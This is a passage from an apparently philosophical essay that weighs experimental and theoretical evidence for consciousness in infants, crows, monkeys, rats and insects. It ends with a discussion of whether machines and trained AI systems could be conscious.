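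The sharp increase is evidence against one simple alternative, that the brain response just gets stronger the longer a face is on the screen. But infants, unlike adults, can't confirm that they begin to see the face when the response jumps. The late response might also reflect something other than experience. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* describes a similar response to masked pictures and notes that researchers have linked it to recognition memory. Kouider, as quoted by Gabrielsen, thought that the response showed the image entering working memory, and that consciousness is "composed of working memory". Someone who rejects that view of consciousness could agree that five-month-olds briefly remember the face and still doubt that they experience it.

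In *Are Infants Conscious?*, Passos-Ferreira (2023) defends the bolder conclusion that infants are conscious from birth. Almost no one remembers being a newborn, so we can learn about newborn experience only from the outside. She takes principles that connect experience with behaviour and brain activity in adults and applies them to babies. She admits that behaviour can be misleading. A two-month-old who smiles at her mother seems to be having an experience, but the smile could be an automatic result of the brain maturing. Passos-Ferreira therefore combines behaviour with brain activity and with what the main theories of consciousness imply about infants, and thinks that together they give strong reason to believe that newborns are conscious.

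Later experiments have found further similarities to adults. In one, which resembles the imaginary songbird test, researchers played newborns and three-month-olds a series of tones with an overall pattern, then occasionally broke it. The infants' brains responded much as conscious adults' brains do. Another study found that several large networks associated with consciousness in adults already exist at birth, though they are immature. Infants of three to five months also have an attentional blink, though it lasts longer than in adults.

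A 2021 study of masking by Nakashima and colleagues poses the most serious challenge. Young infants apparently perceive objects that a mask would hide from an adult, and masking starts to work as it does in adults only at about six or seven months. According to recurrent processing theory, masks work by disrupting feedback loops, so young infants may not have these loops yet. If they don't, they could perceive an object without experiencing it. The result also raises a problem for Kouider's study, which relied on masks to hide the briefest faces from five-month-olds. His masks may have worked differently, but if they didn't, the sharp increase in the late response at that age would need another explanation.

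A workspace theorist and a recurrent processing theorist can therefore draw opposite conclusions about a four-month-old from much the same evidence. Published views on when experience begins range from before the 24th week of pregnancy to more than six months after birth. Whether we should think newborns are conscious depends partly on which theories of consciousness we take seriously, so more recordings of the late response would not settle the question.

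### Crows and a faint stimulus

A bird's brain has no layered cortex like a mammal's, so researchers look for neurons that do the same work rather than for the same structure. In 2020 Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert published recordings from two carrion crows trained to indicate whether they had seen a stimulus so faint that they sometimes missed it. The crows also sometimes answered "yes" when nothing had appeared. They could answer only after a delay, when a coloured cue showed them which head movement meant "yes" on that trial.

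The delay lets experimenters distinguish neurons with different roles. Neurons that only register the stimulus should respond the same way whether or not the crow notices it. Neurons that only prepare a movement should not respond differently for "yes" and "no" answers before the cue, because the crow does not yet know which movement to make. The experimenters recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area often compared to the prefrontal cortex in mammals. Güntürkün (2021) explains in *The conscious crow* that the activity of some neurons there matched the answer the crow was about to give, rather than the stimulus or the movement. This activity occurred about 380 to 1000 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared.

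Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, accepts that the experiment isolates the crow's decision about whether a stimulus was there, but objects that a brain can make such a decision without any experience. Neuroscientists have recorded similar activity in other species without concluding that it shows consciousness. Whenever an animal chooses between two responses to an ambiguous stimulus, something in its brain must differ depending on which it chooses. If that difference were enough for consciousness, nearly every active animal would be conscious. Nieder and his colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether crows have phenomenal consciousness.

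The crow's answer also may not be a report of anything. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* describes how the patient GY tended to answer "no" when asked whether a stimulus was present in his blind field. The tendency disappeared when he could guess "yes" if he was unsure. The paper suggests that GY's original answers described his awareness, whereas monkeys doing a similar task are deciding how to get a reward. A trained crow may be doing the same as the monkeys.

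The recordings are better evidence of a workspace than of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* compares the area to a workspace because the area seems to hold information about the stimulus and make it available for action. *Neuronal correlates of endogenous selective attention in the endbrain of crows* supports this comparison with other recordings, in which neurons in the same area keep colours in working memory and reflect which location the bird is attending to. But a workspace has to share information with many systems, and so far the experiments mainly show that information guides one trained response. Gutfreund could also say that attention and working memory explain everything the neurons do.

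Recurrent processing theory requires feedback only within the sensory areas, so on this theory the experimenters recorded from the wrong place. *Conscious birds* explains that, on this theory, feedback to areas like the prefrontal cortex matters only for making an experience available for report. Another review, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, concludes that the evidence from birds is so far consistent with workspace theory, recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. Researchers also disagree about when the crow becomes aware of the stimulus. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* points to a response at about 225 milliseconds, before the activity that tracks the bird's answer.

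### Monkeys and a misleading star

The crow experiment compared stimuli that the birds detected with stimuli they missed, but it could not show that they had perceived a missed stimulus unconsciously. In *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which conscious and unconscious perception should have opposite effects. They first tested it on 36 people. Two treasure chests appeared on a screen, a star flashed at one of them, and the reward was always in the other.

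When the star was easy to see, people quickly learned to choose the other chest. When it disappeared behind a mask after 17 or 33 milliseconds, they said they had seen nothing, but they wrongly chose the chest with the star more than half the time. Rhesus monkeys behaved in the same way. They learned to avoid a visible star, but chose correctly only 43.5% of the time when it was masked, even after hundreds of trials. If the monkeys had failed to perceive the masked star, they should have been right about half the time.

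Crump and Birch's *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* describes a related task that showed a similar pattern. Four monkeys and 145 people had to find a target that always appeared on the opposite side of the screen from a cue. They found it faster after a cue that lasted 250 milliseconds than after one that carried no information, and slower after a masked cue.

Monkeys might do better with longer cues only because a longer cue is a stronger signal. To test this in people, the experimenters told some participants about the masked cues partway through the task. Many of them then reported seeing the cues and performed nearly as well as people with visible ones, even though the cues were no stronger than before. Crump and Birch agree that this makes the signal-strength explanation unlikely for people. But nobody can give monkeys the same instruction, so applying the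 result to them requires a further argument from analogy. The analogy is persuasive for monkeys, though it would not be for bees, because monkeys' brains are so similar to ours. But that similarity had already made it very plausible that monkeys are conscious.

The instructions also raise Phillips's worry about reports. People who could see the masked cues once they knew about them may have seen them faintly all along and not thought to mention it.

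The neuroscientist Robert Hampton (2021) makes a more basic objection in *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* He wants a theory of what consciousness does that would explain why looking away from a star requires it. People can learn complex motor skills and the rules of an artificial grammar unconsciously, so it is surprising that they would need consciousness for something so simple. Without such a theory, he thinks the experiment shows one more similarity between monkeys and people, which will please those who already believe in animal consciousness but won't settle the question for others.

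Hampton also disputes the experimenters' description of their result as a double dissociation, which is often regarded as the best evidence for two separate systems. A double dissociation requires two manipulations that affect two outcomes in opposite ways, but the monkey experiment manipulated only the duration of the cue and used one kind of task. Gutfreund suggests that this pattern could arise without experience if a brief cue attracts attention by reflex, while a longer one enters working memory, which allows the animal to override the reflex.

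Ben-Haim and colleagues sometimes claim only to have evidence of conscious vision in monkeys "or a similarly characterized processing mode". The experiment supports this weaker claim quite well, because it shows that monkeys process longer cues in a way that lets them act against an automatic tendency, as people do when they see the cue. Gutfreund's charge of circularity applies to the stronger claim that the monkeys' vision is conscious, because the experimenters used human reports to establish that this kind of processing is conscious.

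### Repeating a test and finding a different one

Of these experiments, the work on rats does the most to distinguish the proposed mechanism from simpler explanations. It comes closest to Hampton's standard for a double dissociation, because damage to one area reduced avoidance but not sensitivity, and damage to another did the reverse. The infant study does the least, because it had no behavioural measure of what the infants saw on the same trials. The crow and monkey experiments exclude important rival explanations, but neither excludes working memory without experience. However, the rat experiments address the narrower question of whether rats have the mechanism that makes pain unpleasant, and a sceptic who thinks rats feel nothing can regard it as a mechanism for unfelt aversion.

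Researchers have since tested the effect of cingulate damage in mice, using chemicals to kill the neurons. In *Electroacupuncture inhibited carrageenan-induced pain aversion by activating GABAergic neurons in the ACC*, these mice no longer avoided a place associated with a painful injection, but still withdrew their paws from a touch at the same pressure. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke, and shows that it is not peculiar to rats. But if the damage in rats worked by disrupting learning, it would probably do the same in mice, so the repetition hardly helps to decide between the two explanations.

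In a different kind of experiment, Fuchs and colleagues injected morphine into the anterior cingulate of rats. It reduced their avoidance without changing how readily they withdrew their paws, as one would expect from the reports of people who take morphine. Shriver also describes an experiment in which monkeys held down a button to get food while the experimenters heated their skin. They released the button to stop the heat when it became too painful. In a separate task, they pressed a button to signal that the heat had dropped to a harmless level. After damage to a region connected to the insula, another area involved in the unpleasantness of pain, they stopped escaping the heat but could still tell when it was harmless. The monkeys had learned what to do before the damage, so a failure to learn would not explain why they stopped escaping.

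Suppose three experiments each produce a result that is four times as likely under the proposed mechanism as under its main rival. If the results are independent once we fix which mechanism is present, together they favour the proposed mechanism by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to one. But if the second and third experiments repeat the first, and the rival would produce the same result every time, the evidence favours the proposed mechanism by only four to one. Most real experiments fall in between, because researchers change some things and keep others the same.

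Experiments can also seem more independent than they are. All four signatures come from studies in which people reported what they felt or saw, so if people fail to report faint experiences, the same error could affect all four.

Researchers can infer what an animal sees from its eye movements instead of relying on trained answers. *A new no-report paradigm* describes an experiment on binocular rivalry in which each eye's picture contained a small dot that kept jumping to a new place. Six people followed the dot in whichever picture they were seeing and pressed buttons to report which picture it was. From gaze alone, the experimenters could infer the picture correctly 93% of the time on average. They then used the method with two monkeys who had never learned to report what they saw. This method is much less open to the objection that a monkey's "yes" is only an attempt to get a reward, but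 it still assumes that monkeys, like people, follow the dot in the picture they are seeing.

Crump and Birch propose a more precise version of Birch's search for a cluster of abilities that masking removes. Researchers would gradually vary how long a stimulus lasts and look for a duration, say 50 milliseconds, at which an animal's performance suddenly improves. They would then check whether performance improves at the same duration in tasks that involve trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning, combining different senses or judging one's own certainty. If longer stimuli helped only because they were stronger, there would be no obvious reason for such different abilities to improve at the same duration. Crump and Birch think a shared threshold would be convincing evidence of a distinction between conscious and unconscious perception, even in bees, crabs or octopuses, whose brains are very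 unlike ours.

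## Does the insect brain contain a mechanism sufficient for experience?

The experiments on rats, infants, crows and monkeys looked for something that accompanies experience in people. The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein instead started with a mechanism they think is enough for experience in people, and looked for its counterpart in insects. They published the argument in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (Barron and Klein, 2016) and expanded it in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (Klein and Barron, 2016).

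1. In people, a group of structures beneath the cortex, including the midbrain, is sufficient for the capacity for experience. (This is a sufficiency claim about the source population.)
2. These structures are sufficient because they combine information about the body, its surroundings and its needs into a single model for choosing actions. Another brain that does the same therefore has the capacity too. (This extends the sufficiency claim to the target population.)
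3. The insect brain does the same. (This is the presence claim.)
4. So insects have the capacity for experience.

### Merker's midbrain hypothesis

Both sufficiency claims come from the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker. A thirsty deer that hears a wolf near a stream has to decide what to do based on how thirsty it is, where the water and the wolf are relative to its body, and which movements it could make. Merker thinks that vertebrates combine this information beneath the cortex. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, integrates sight, hearing and touch into a map of the space around the animal. The hypothalamus tracks needs such as water and food. In the basal ganglia and several neighbouring structures, possible actions compete, and the winner controls what the animal does.

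The shared map also helps an animal correct for its own movements. When the deer turns its head, the image of the stream sweeps across its eyes, although the stream has not moved. Making the correction once is more efficient than making it separately for each sense, and using several senses makes it more accurate. Merker proposes that the resulting model gives the animal a single point of view on the world, and that this makes experience possible.

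### Is the human midbrain enough without the cortex?

Klein and Barron cite evidence from people. Damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, but the capacity for experience doesn't seem to depend reliably on any part of the cortex. It is much more sensitive to midbrain damage. Many general anaesthetics act mainly beneath the cortex, and renewed activity there predicts when people will regain consciousness.

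Most of this evidence shows at best that the midbrain is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. Damage to the midbrain might end consciousness only because the midbrain keeps the cortex working. People can lose any one part of the cortex and remain conscious, but this is weak evidence that they could remain conscious without any cortex at all.

Better evidence would come from people who have a midbrain and no cortex. Merker therefore relied heavily on children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of the cortex. According to Birch, Merker interviewed many of their carers and analysed thousands of emails from them. The children turned towards things, seemed to recognise objects and people, and seemed to show emotion when they met someone familiar, such as a brother or sister.

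In *Why fish do not feel pain*, the neuroscientist Brian Key (2016) objects that these children are unusual. Most babies with the condition die before birth or within weeks of it, and most who live longer are in a vegetative state. The more responsive children may have more working cortex. In one review Key cites, 70% of patients had remnants of the cortex at the back of the brain and 40% at the front. A remnant can be enough to preserve an ability. After experimenters removed most of the olfactory bulb from rodents, leaving about a fifth of the units that process smells, the animals still distinguished smells as well as undamaged rodents did.

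Damaged tissue may do very little, so Key's objection does not show that the remnants of cortex produced the children's behaviour. But Merker's claim requires evidence of experience without any working cortex, and these children cannot provide it because nobody knows how much of their cortex works. Birch adds that the children cannot report what they feel. Inferring experience from their smiles relies on an analogy with healthy children, and a sceptic who rejects such analogies for insects may reject this one too.

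The evidence from anaesthesia has similar weaknesses. In 2012 Långsjö and colleagues scanned people who were waking from it, and treated opening their eyes on command as a sign that they were conscious. The philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson pointed out that some of the cortex was active too. Klein and Barron (2016) reply to their critics in *Insect consciousness* that there was very little activity in the cortex outside the anterior cingulate, the area that experimenters destroyed in the rats. They argue that people with damage to the anterior cingulate on both sides may stop moving and speaking but are probably still conscious. Birch replies that even a little activity in the cortex prevents the study from showing what the midbrain does alone. Unconscious people also sometimes respond to simple commands, so opening one's eyes on command is weak evidence of experience.

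Blindsight seems to count directly against Merker, because people with blindsight have an intact midbrain. They can still locate objects in the blind part of their visual field. In *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?*, a collection of short statements by Birch, Broom and colleagues (2022), the neuroscientist Victor Lamme explains that they can do this because signals from the eye take another route, through the superior colliculus. So the superior colliculus, the structure that matters most to Merker's account of seeing, appears to guide behaviour without visual experience.

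Klein and Barron agree that the human cortex shapes what people experience, but reply that their claim is about the capacity to have any experience at all. A patient with blindsight has lost one kind of experience but is still conscious. This answers the objection, but if the loss of any particular experience counts only as a change in content, studies of patients who remain conscious can hardly test the claim about capacity. A bee's experience would also have to be an experience of something, and Klein and Barron take no position on whether structures beneath the human cortex are sufficient for any particular visual experience.

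Mallatt and his co-author Todd Feinberg mostly agree with Klein and Barron about insects, but think the controversial parts of Merker's theory weaken the argument. To repair it, they suggest that when the cortex evolved in mammals, it took over work that structures beneath it had once done. People might then need a cortex to be conscious even if a fish or a bee would not. Klein and Barron find this worth exploring, and point out that an animal with a damaged cortex differs from one that never had a cortex.

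That is true, but the suggestion makes the human evidence much less useful, which is an example of Birch's dilemma of demandingness. If a person without a cortex would have no experience, the human midbrain is not sufficient for experience on its own, and the claim that the midbrain is sufficient in other animals becomes a hypothesis about evolution. The argument would then no longer start from people who can report what they feel.

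*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* also objects that Merker defended his theory with observations of how rats move after losing the cortex. Movement is a poor guide to experience in rats for the same reason as in insects. The paper adds that most neuroscientists think human experience requires the cortex, but the matter is not settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several researchers besides Merker, including Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, whose theories link experience to midbrain areas that all vertebrates have.

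### The central complex and its neighbours

An insect's brain looks nothing like a vertebrate's midbrain, so Klein and Barron compare their parts by function. In their account, the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, corresponds to the midbrain's superior colliculus. It receives information about moving objects, the position of the insect's body and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which insects can use as a compass. It also helps the insect steer and reach for things. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman found that activity in the central complex of fruit flies tracks the direction the fly is facing, using either landmarks or the fly's own movements.

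Other parts of the insect brain perform the remaining functions that Merker assigns to the structures beneath the human cortex. The mushroom bodies store what the insect has learned about smells and other stimuli. Small clusters of neurons change the insect's responses according to whether it is hungry, full or sleepy, much as the hypothalamus does. Signals from all these parts converge on a large region called the protocerebrum, where possible actions compete.

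Merker himself excluded insects in 2007 because he relied on an older view that the insect brain mainly receives sensory signals, while clusters of nerve cells along the body determine how the insect moves. Klein and Barron consider this view outdated. They cite, for example, a wasp that preys on cockroaches by injecting venom into the brain, close to the central complex, which leaves the cockroach unable to control its behaviour. If the clusters along the body determined how the cockroach moves, such a small disturbance in the brain should not have this effect. Merker has since welcomed the evidence that insects integrate information centrally.

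A more familiar objection is that insect brains are too small. A honey bee has fewer than a million neurons, compared with about 68 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a person. Klein and Barron answer that the number matters only if it limits what the brain can do. The human nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, is bigger than a bee's entire brain, yet bees perform a similar function with a few widely branching neurons. Large numbers of neurons are therefore not always needed, though Klein and Barron accept that larger brains are probably more precise and can store more.

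The comparison might also be too loose. Nearly every animal that moves combines information from several senses and uses it to act, and some critics object that by this standard any animal with a central nervous system would be conscious. Klein and Barron try to show that their standard excludes some animals. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but each sense organ steers its own part of the body, so nothing combines the information. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* combines information and can learn, but has no sense of where things are. A hungry worm searches at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm lacks the kind of model that makes experience possible.

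These cases give the standard some content. But even if the bee has a spatial model and the worm does not, the human evidence does not show that experience begins with such a model.

If insects and vertebrates inherited their mechanisms from a common ancestor, Sober's argument would favour similar mental states in both. Lampreys, which belong to an ancient group of jawless fish, have the key parts of Merker's system, and crustaceans and spiders have versions of the central complex. Both systems may therefore be more than 500 million years old. Strausfeld and Hirth argued for a common origin in 2013, but they matched the central complex with the basal ganglia, not the superior colliculus. If the two systems evolved separately, which Klein and Barron say is still unclear, they are alike only in function.

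In 2021 Brad Hulse, Hannah Haberkern and colleagues published a map of the connections between neurons (a connectome) in the fruit fly's central complex. They identified circuits suited to navigation and to choosing actions according to context, the kind of functions Klein and Barron had already attributed to the region. The map makes it easier to check whether the proposed mechanism is present, because researchers can trace where signals about direction meet signals about the fly's internal state. It does not show how closely these circuits' functions match those of the human midbrain, and nobody has an equally complete map of that region.

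### Could a robot meet the same description?

Some doubt that insects would have experience even if they had the model Klein and Barron describe. Birch reports that opponents of insect consciousness often argue that an engineer could build a robot with such a model, and nobody would think the robot felt anything. Allen-Hermanson calls bees "natural zombies", meaning that they may have all the abilities without any experience, and the philosopher Christopher Hill and the biologist Shelley Adamo have raised similar doubts. A bee certainly needs a model of its body and surroundings to forage and find its way home, but the dispute is about why having that model should amount to experience.

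Klein and Barron think two worries lie behind this objection. One is the hard problem of why any physical process should feel like something. They expect scientific progress to show what is wrong with arguments that rely on imagining, for example, an insect that has all the right functions but feels nothing. This worry also applies to humans, because a sceptic can imagine a human brain that works normally without experience.

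The other worry goes back to Conwy Lloyd Morgan, who advised investigators not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. Many people conclude that the burden of proof is on anyone who attributes experience to insects. Klein and Barron reply that this assumes experience is a higher process. If it is ancient and widespread, as they believe, Morgan's rule does not count against attributing it to insects. They also point out that Morgan later allowed higher explanations when there was independent evidence for them, and they claim to offer such evidence.

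These replies show that the objection does not refute Klein and Barron's view, but they give no reason to accept it. Even an ordinary cleaning robot combines signals from several sensors into a map of the room, tracks its own position, and returns to its charger when the battery is low. Klein and Barron said in 2016 that, as far as they knew, no existing machine had the right kind of integration, so they must think that such a robot's model is too simple. One could also require the model to include memories, several competing needs, or new relations between unfamiliar objects. But each requirement needs a reason to think it matters for experience, and evidence that insects meet it.

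Klein and Barron also want the relevant functions to be closely related to problems that living things solved as they evolved. This requirement could exclude robots, but it would need a justification too. They think experience depends on how a brain processes information, so they cannot easily justify the requirement by appealing to the fact that a bee is made of living cells.

Key proposes a stricter requirement, that a conscious nervous system must contain networks that observe and represent its own sensory processing. Klein and Barron suspect that Key is imagining a second brain watching the first. They reply that insects already have such networks if he means only that later stages of processing summarise earlier ones and send signals back to them, but they doubt that this would satisfy him.

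### Which premise carries most of the doubt

Recent research on insects has mainly strengthened the evidence about what they can do. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* recounts one of the review's examples, in which male fruit flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol even though it shortens their lives. Queen Mary University of London's *Do insects experience consciousness?* quotes the review's conclusion that there is an "increasing probability" of some form of experience in insects. Chittka and colleagues also say that formal certainty is still impossible, and that researchers have not agreed which combination of abilities and brain activity produces consciousness even in people.

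The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a recent statement by scientists and philosophers, recognises a realistic possibility of experience in insects. *Phenomenal interface theory* notes that the declaration relies heavily on behavioural signs, and argues that such evidence will remain unsatisfying without a theory of how and why insects could be conscious. Klein and Barron agree that behaviour is not enough. Barron and a colleague had trained honey bees to choose between two visual patterns, giving them a reward for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one. The bees could also leave without choosing, and did so more often when the task was hard. They may have been responding to their own uncertainty, but Klein and Barron accept that a bee might simply leave when neither pattern attracts it more than the other.

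Most of the doubt about their argument now concerns the two sufficiency claims. Researchers can keep testing the presence claim by recording from insect brains and tracing their connections, and results so far broadly support it. The claim about the human midbrain still depends on a few ambiguous cases, and the step from people to insects depends on a theory of which functions matter. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that these core assumptions have received little scrutiny. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, notes that current theories disagree about whether experience requires particular neural structures at all.

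As in the songbird calculation, better evidence that insects have the mechanism cannot make up for doubt about whether it is sufficient. Someone who rejects Merker's theory can still think bees are fairly likely to be conscious, but would need a different argument.

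## How does finding a different mechanism weaken the conclusion?

Researchers often know what an animal can do long before they know how its brain does it, and they may later find that it uses an unfamiliar mechanism. If songbirds turned out to notice changed patterns of sound using only a tally, their success would no longer be a reason to think they have a workspace. It is less clear how much this should weaken the conclusion that they hear consciously, because a different mechanism might also produce conscious hearing.

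### The faulty fuel gauge

Mckilliam describes someone who borrows a car, sees that the fuel gauge is low, and infers that the tank is nearly empty. The owner then tells him that the gauge has been stuck on empty for months. The tank may still be nearly empty, but the gauge reading is no longer a reason to think so. Philosophers call information like this an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. If the owner had instead said that she filled the tank an hour ago, that would be a rebutting defeater, because it would give the driver a reason to think his conclusion was false.

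Rebutting defeaters, which here would be evidence that a being lacks an experience, are hard to find when the being cannot report. A person can say that she heard nothing, but to show that songbirds do not consciously hear, researchers would have to know what conscious hearing requires and establish that the birds lack it. Research on sufficient mechanisms does not show what conscious hearing requires.

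Mckilliam thinks that discovering a profoundly different mechanism is like learning that the gauge is stuck. The driver's estimate would return to what it was before he looked at the gauge. In the songbird calculation, the effect is somewhat stronger. If anatomists established that birds which had passed the first test had only a tally, the probability of conscious hearing would fall from 0.56 to 0.1. This is well below the initial 0.34, because much of that 0.34 came from the possibility that the birds had a workspace.

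The discovery would not weaken the conclusion for someone who thought a tally was as likely as a workspace to produce conscious hearing. But she would need a reason to think so, and Mckilliam argues that the birds' behaviour cannot provide one.

### What follows from a shared ability

His argument begins with categories defined by what things can do. For someone stranded on a desert island, jet-skis and hot-air balloons both belong to the category of things that could get her off it. But she could study balloons for years and learn almost nothing about jet-skis, because they work so differently.

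Categories defined by function, such as money, still support a few inferences. Anything that people use as money must be hard to get except by trading, or nobody would trade goods for it, and it must last long enough for people to save it. Someone who knows only that Indigenous peoples in North America used wampum as currency can therefore infer that it was fairly durable and hard to get without trading, but not what it looked like. Mckilliam concludes that a category of this kind supports inferences only about the properties something needs in order to belong to it.

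The beings that show the behavioural markers of consciousness form a category of this kind. To belong, a being only needs certain abilities, such as relearning quickly when a cue's meaning reverses or combining information from different senses. We could therefore infer that every member has experience if experience were necessary for these abilities.

Mckilliam considers two ways of showing that experience is necessary for these abilities. One is to reflect on the concepts involved, as when we work out that a triangle must have three sides. But many philosophers think we can coherently describe a being that has all our abilities and no experience, even if no such being could exist, whereas nobody can coherently describe a four-sided triangle. The other is to investigate beings that have the abilities but work very differently from us, and find out whether they all have experience. Researchers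 would already need to know which of these beings are conscious, which is what they are trying to discover.

If a creature shares our abilities but not our way of producing them, the abilities alone give us no basis for attributing experience to it. Other people's brains also work in much the same way as ours, so we do have a basis for attributing experience to them.

Mckilliam shows that nobody has ruled out a being with the markers but no experience, which is weaker than showing that such a being is possible.

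Mckilliam illustrates the argument with an imaginary animal or machine that has the whole cluster of abilities and loses them all when experimenters mask a stimulus. Until researchers look inside, this is compelling evidence that it has the kind of processing that feels like something in people. But they might then find that it has only one mode of processing. In people, conscious and unconscious processing are distinct, so it makes sense that a mask can prevent the first and leave the second. In this creature, the mask might only make the signal too weak for any of the abilities, so they would disappear together without the loss of a special kind of processing.

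The creature could still be conscious, since its single mode of processing may always produce experience. The researchers have lost their evidence that it is conscious without gaining any evidence that it isn't. The example also bears on the shared threshold that Crump and Birch hope to find in animals such as bees. Even if several of a bee's abilities improved at the same stimulus duration, it would be worth checking whether its brain processes shorter and longer stimuli differently.

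### How different is too different?

No animal's brain works exactly like a human one, and human brains differ from each other. If every difference undercut the evidence, we could not even make inferences about other people. To decide which differences are profound, Mckilliam borrows the model-to-mechanism mapping criterion from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver. Under this criterion, a model describes a mechanism only if the model's parts correspond, at least roughly, to parts and activities of the real system.

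Mckilliam explains this with mousetraps. A simple model of a mousetrap has a detector connected to a detainer, so that the trap holds a mouse after detecting it. In a snap trap, the trigger is the detector and the spring-loaded bar is the detainer. Mckilliam also describes a trap that a fellow camper made by pushing a stick through an empty beer can, covering the can with peanut butter and balancing it over a bucket. When a mouse climbed onto the can, its weight made the can spin and tipped the mouse into the bucket. The can was the detector and the bucket was the detainer, so the model fits this trap too, although the two traps have almost no materials in common. But the model arguably does not fit a glue trap, which attracts mice with a smell and holds them with glue, because no part of it detects them.

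By this criterion, two beings have similar cognitive mechanisms if the same model of conscious processing fits both. Some philosophers would say that a being has a mental state whenever attributing that state helps us predict and control its behaviour, whatever is going on inside. The mapping criterion also requires us to look inside, but not to find the same materials. A songbird whose workspace consisted of unfamiliar circuits could meet it, but one with only a tally could not, because no part of its brain would share information about the sounds with other systems. Mckilliam cites research suggesting that the workspace model fits the fish brain reasonably well, although fish have no counterpart of the mammalian neocortex.

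The result depends on which model researchers start with. The glue trap would fit a model of a mousetrap that required only something to attract mice and something to hold them, but the bucket trap would not fit a model that required a spring. Researchers can use the criterion to check whether a brain fits a given model of the workspace, but not whether the model includes what matters for experience, so they still face Birch's dilemma of demandingness.

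### Behaviour, organisation or living cells

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues suggested that a network might be conscious if it responded to every input exactly as a conscious being would, even if signals passed through it in only one direction. Such a network would lack the loops that recurrent processing theory requires. If matching behaviour is enough for consciousness, no discovery about a being's mechanism could undermine the conclusion that it is conscious.

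Blindsight does not refute this view, because the patients say they see nothing, so their overall behaviour differs from that of people with normal sight. Completely locked-in patients, who are conscious but cannot move at all, show only that behaviour is not necessary for experience. To test whether behaviour is sufficient, we would need a being that behaves exactly like a person in every situation but works differently, and an independent way of knowing whether it has experience.

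Other researchers think that the material or fine details of a brain may matter. The neuroscientist Anil Seth speculates that it could matter that brains are made of cells that maintain themselves. Dung, in *Consciousness without biology*, distinguishes two versions of this idea. In one, a conscious being must be made of the right biological material; in the other, it must carry out certain biological functions, such as metabolism or some kinds of synchronised activity across the brain. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith takes a position in between. He thinks that processing information is not enough, but that self-maintaining neurons may not be essential.

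These views matter less for animals than for machines. Crows and bees have living, self-maintaining cells, so a requirement for such cells gives us no reason to doubt that these animals are conscious. A more specific requirement, such as neurons that work exactly like those in the human cortex, might give us a reason.

Mckilliam gives some initial support to the view that cognitive organisation is what matters, but considers the question open. His proposal to ask what best explains why the abilities occur together would be of little use against someone who thinks experience requires living cells but a machine without them could do everything we do.

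Dung argues against this position by trying to predict what people would conclude in the future. He imagines "psychological duplicates", silicon machines that share the broad organisation of the human mind and would behave as people do in every situation. They also have human-looking faces and skin that feels human. Dung thinks anyone who met them would find their consciousness as obvious as other people's. He argues that if we can predict that further information would justify a belief, we should already revise our views towards it.

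People probably would react to the duplicates this way, but their reaction would be doubtful evidence. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out, people readily attribute minds to anything that seems to act with a purpose, and evolution may have favoured this tendency because overlooking a real agent was more dangerous than imagining one. If so, people would feel equally sure about the duplicates whether or not the duplicates had experience, and their certainty would be as uninformative as the stuck gauge.

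Dung's main argument is about what an ideal science of consciousness would conclude. Researchers already rely on everyday principles. For example, they assume that the better someone sees something, the more likely she is to be conscious of it, and that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. The duplicates would see as well as we do and would report what they saw. Dung sees no good reason to apply these principles only to humans.

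Someone who thinks living cells are necessary will answer that the duplicates would not be conscious because they lack them. In a related objection to conscious computers, John Searle argued that simulating a process does not reproduce it, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* replies that this takes for granted which level of description matters. A computer that simulates calculating a sum, for example, really does calculate it. The duplicates would be conscious if experience is more like calculating, but might not be if it is more like getting wet. If people accept that a machine could think, remember and pay attention as we do, Dung's argument requires them to explain why experience would be the exception, though it does not show that no explanation exists.

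### When researchers can inspect the mechanism

If engineers build a workspace into a machine, they can tell from the design that it has one, without inferring this from its behaviour. This is harder for a system that has acquired most of its organisation through training. Once they know it has one, the main doubt is whether a workspace is sufficient for experience in a machine.

Negro and Mudrik give three reasons why an inference from people is weaker for machines than for animals. Machines share no ancestry with us, the dispute about whether experience could occur in a different material matters more when the material is silicon, and designers may have built in the markers of experience on purpose. If they did, their intentions would explain the markers, and we would have less reason to think that experience is involved.

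Browning and Veit illustrate why shared history matters with the example of unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of this open-ended form of learning can combine several features into one stimulus and learn to value or avoid it. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka regard this ability as a sign of consciousness in animals because they think it evolved together with the whole system that makes experience possible. But they accept that a machine could have the ability without the rest of that system, so they draw no conclusion about whether such a machine would be conscious.

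*From cacophony to hierarchy* notes that developers train current AI systems to reproduce what people say and do. A system trained this way may describe feelings whether or not it has any. Reports are the best evidence of experience in people, but they are weaker evidence in a system that learned to make them by imitating people.

Dung nevertheless describes a method, from work by Tim Bayne and colleagues, for using the same tests on animals and machines. Researchers would start with healthy adults and find measures of consciousness that agree with one another. They would then check whether these measures still agree in infants or other mammals, and rely more on the ones that do. They would move on to disputed cases, such as invertebrates and AI, only after these checks.

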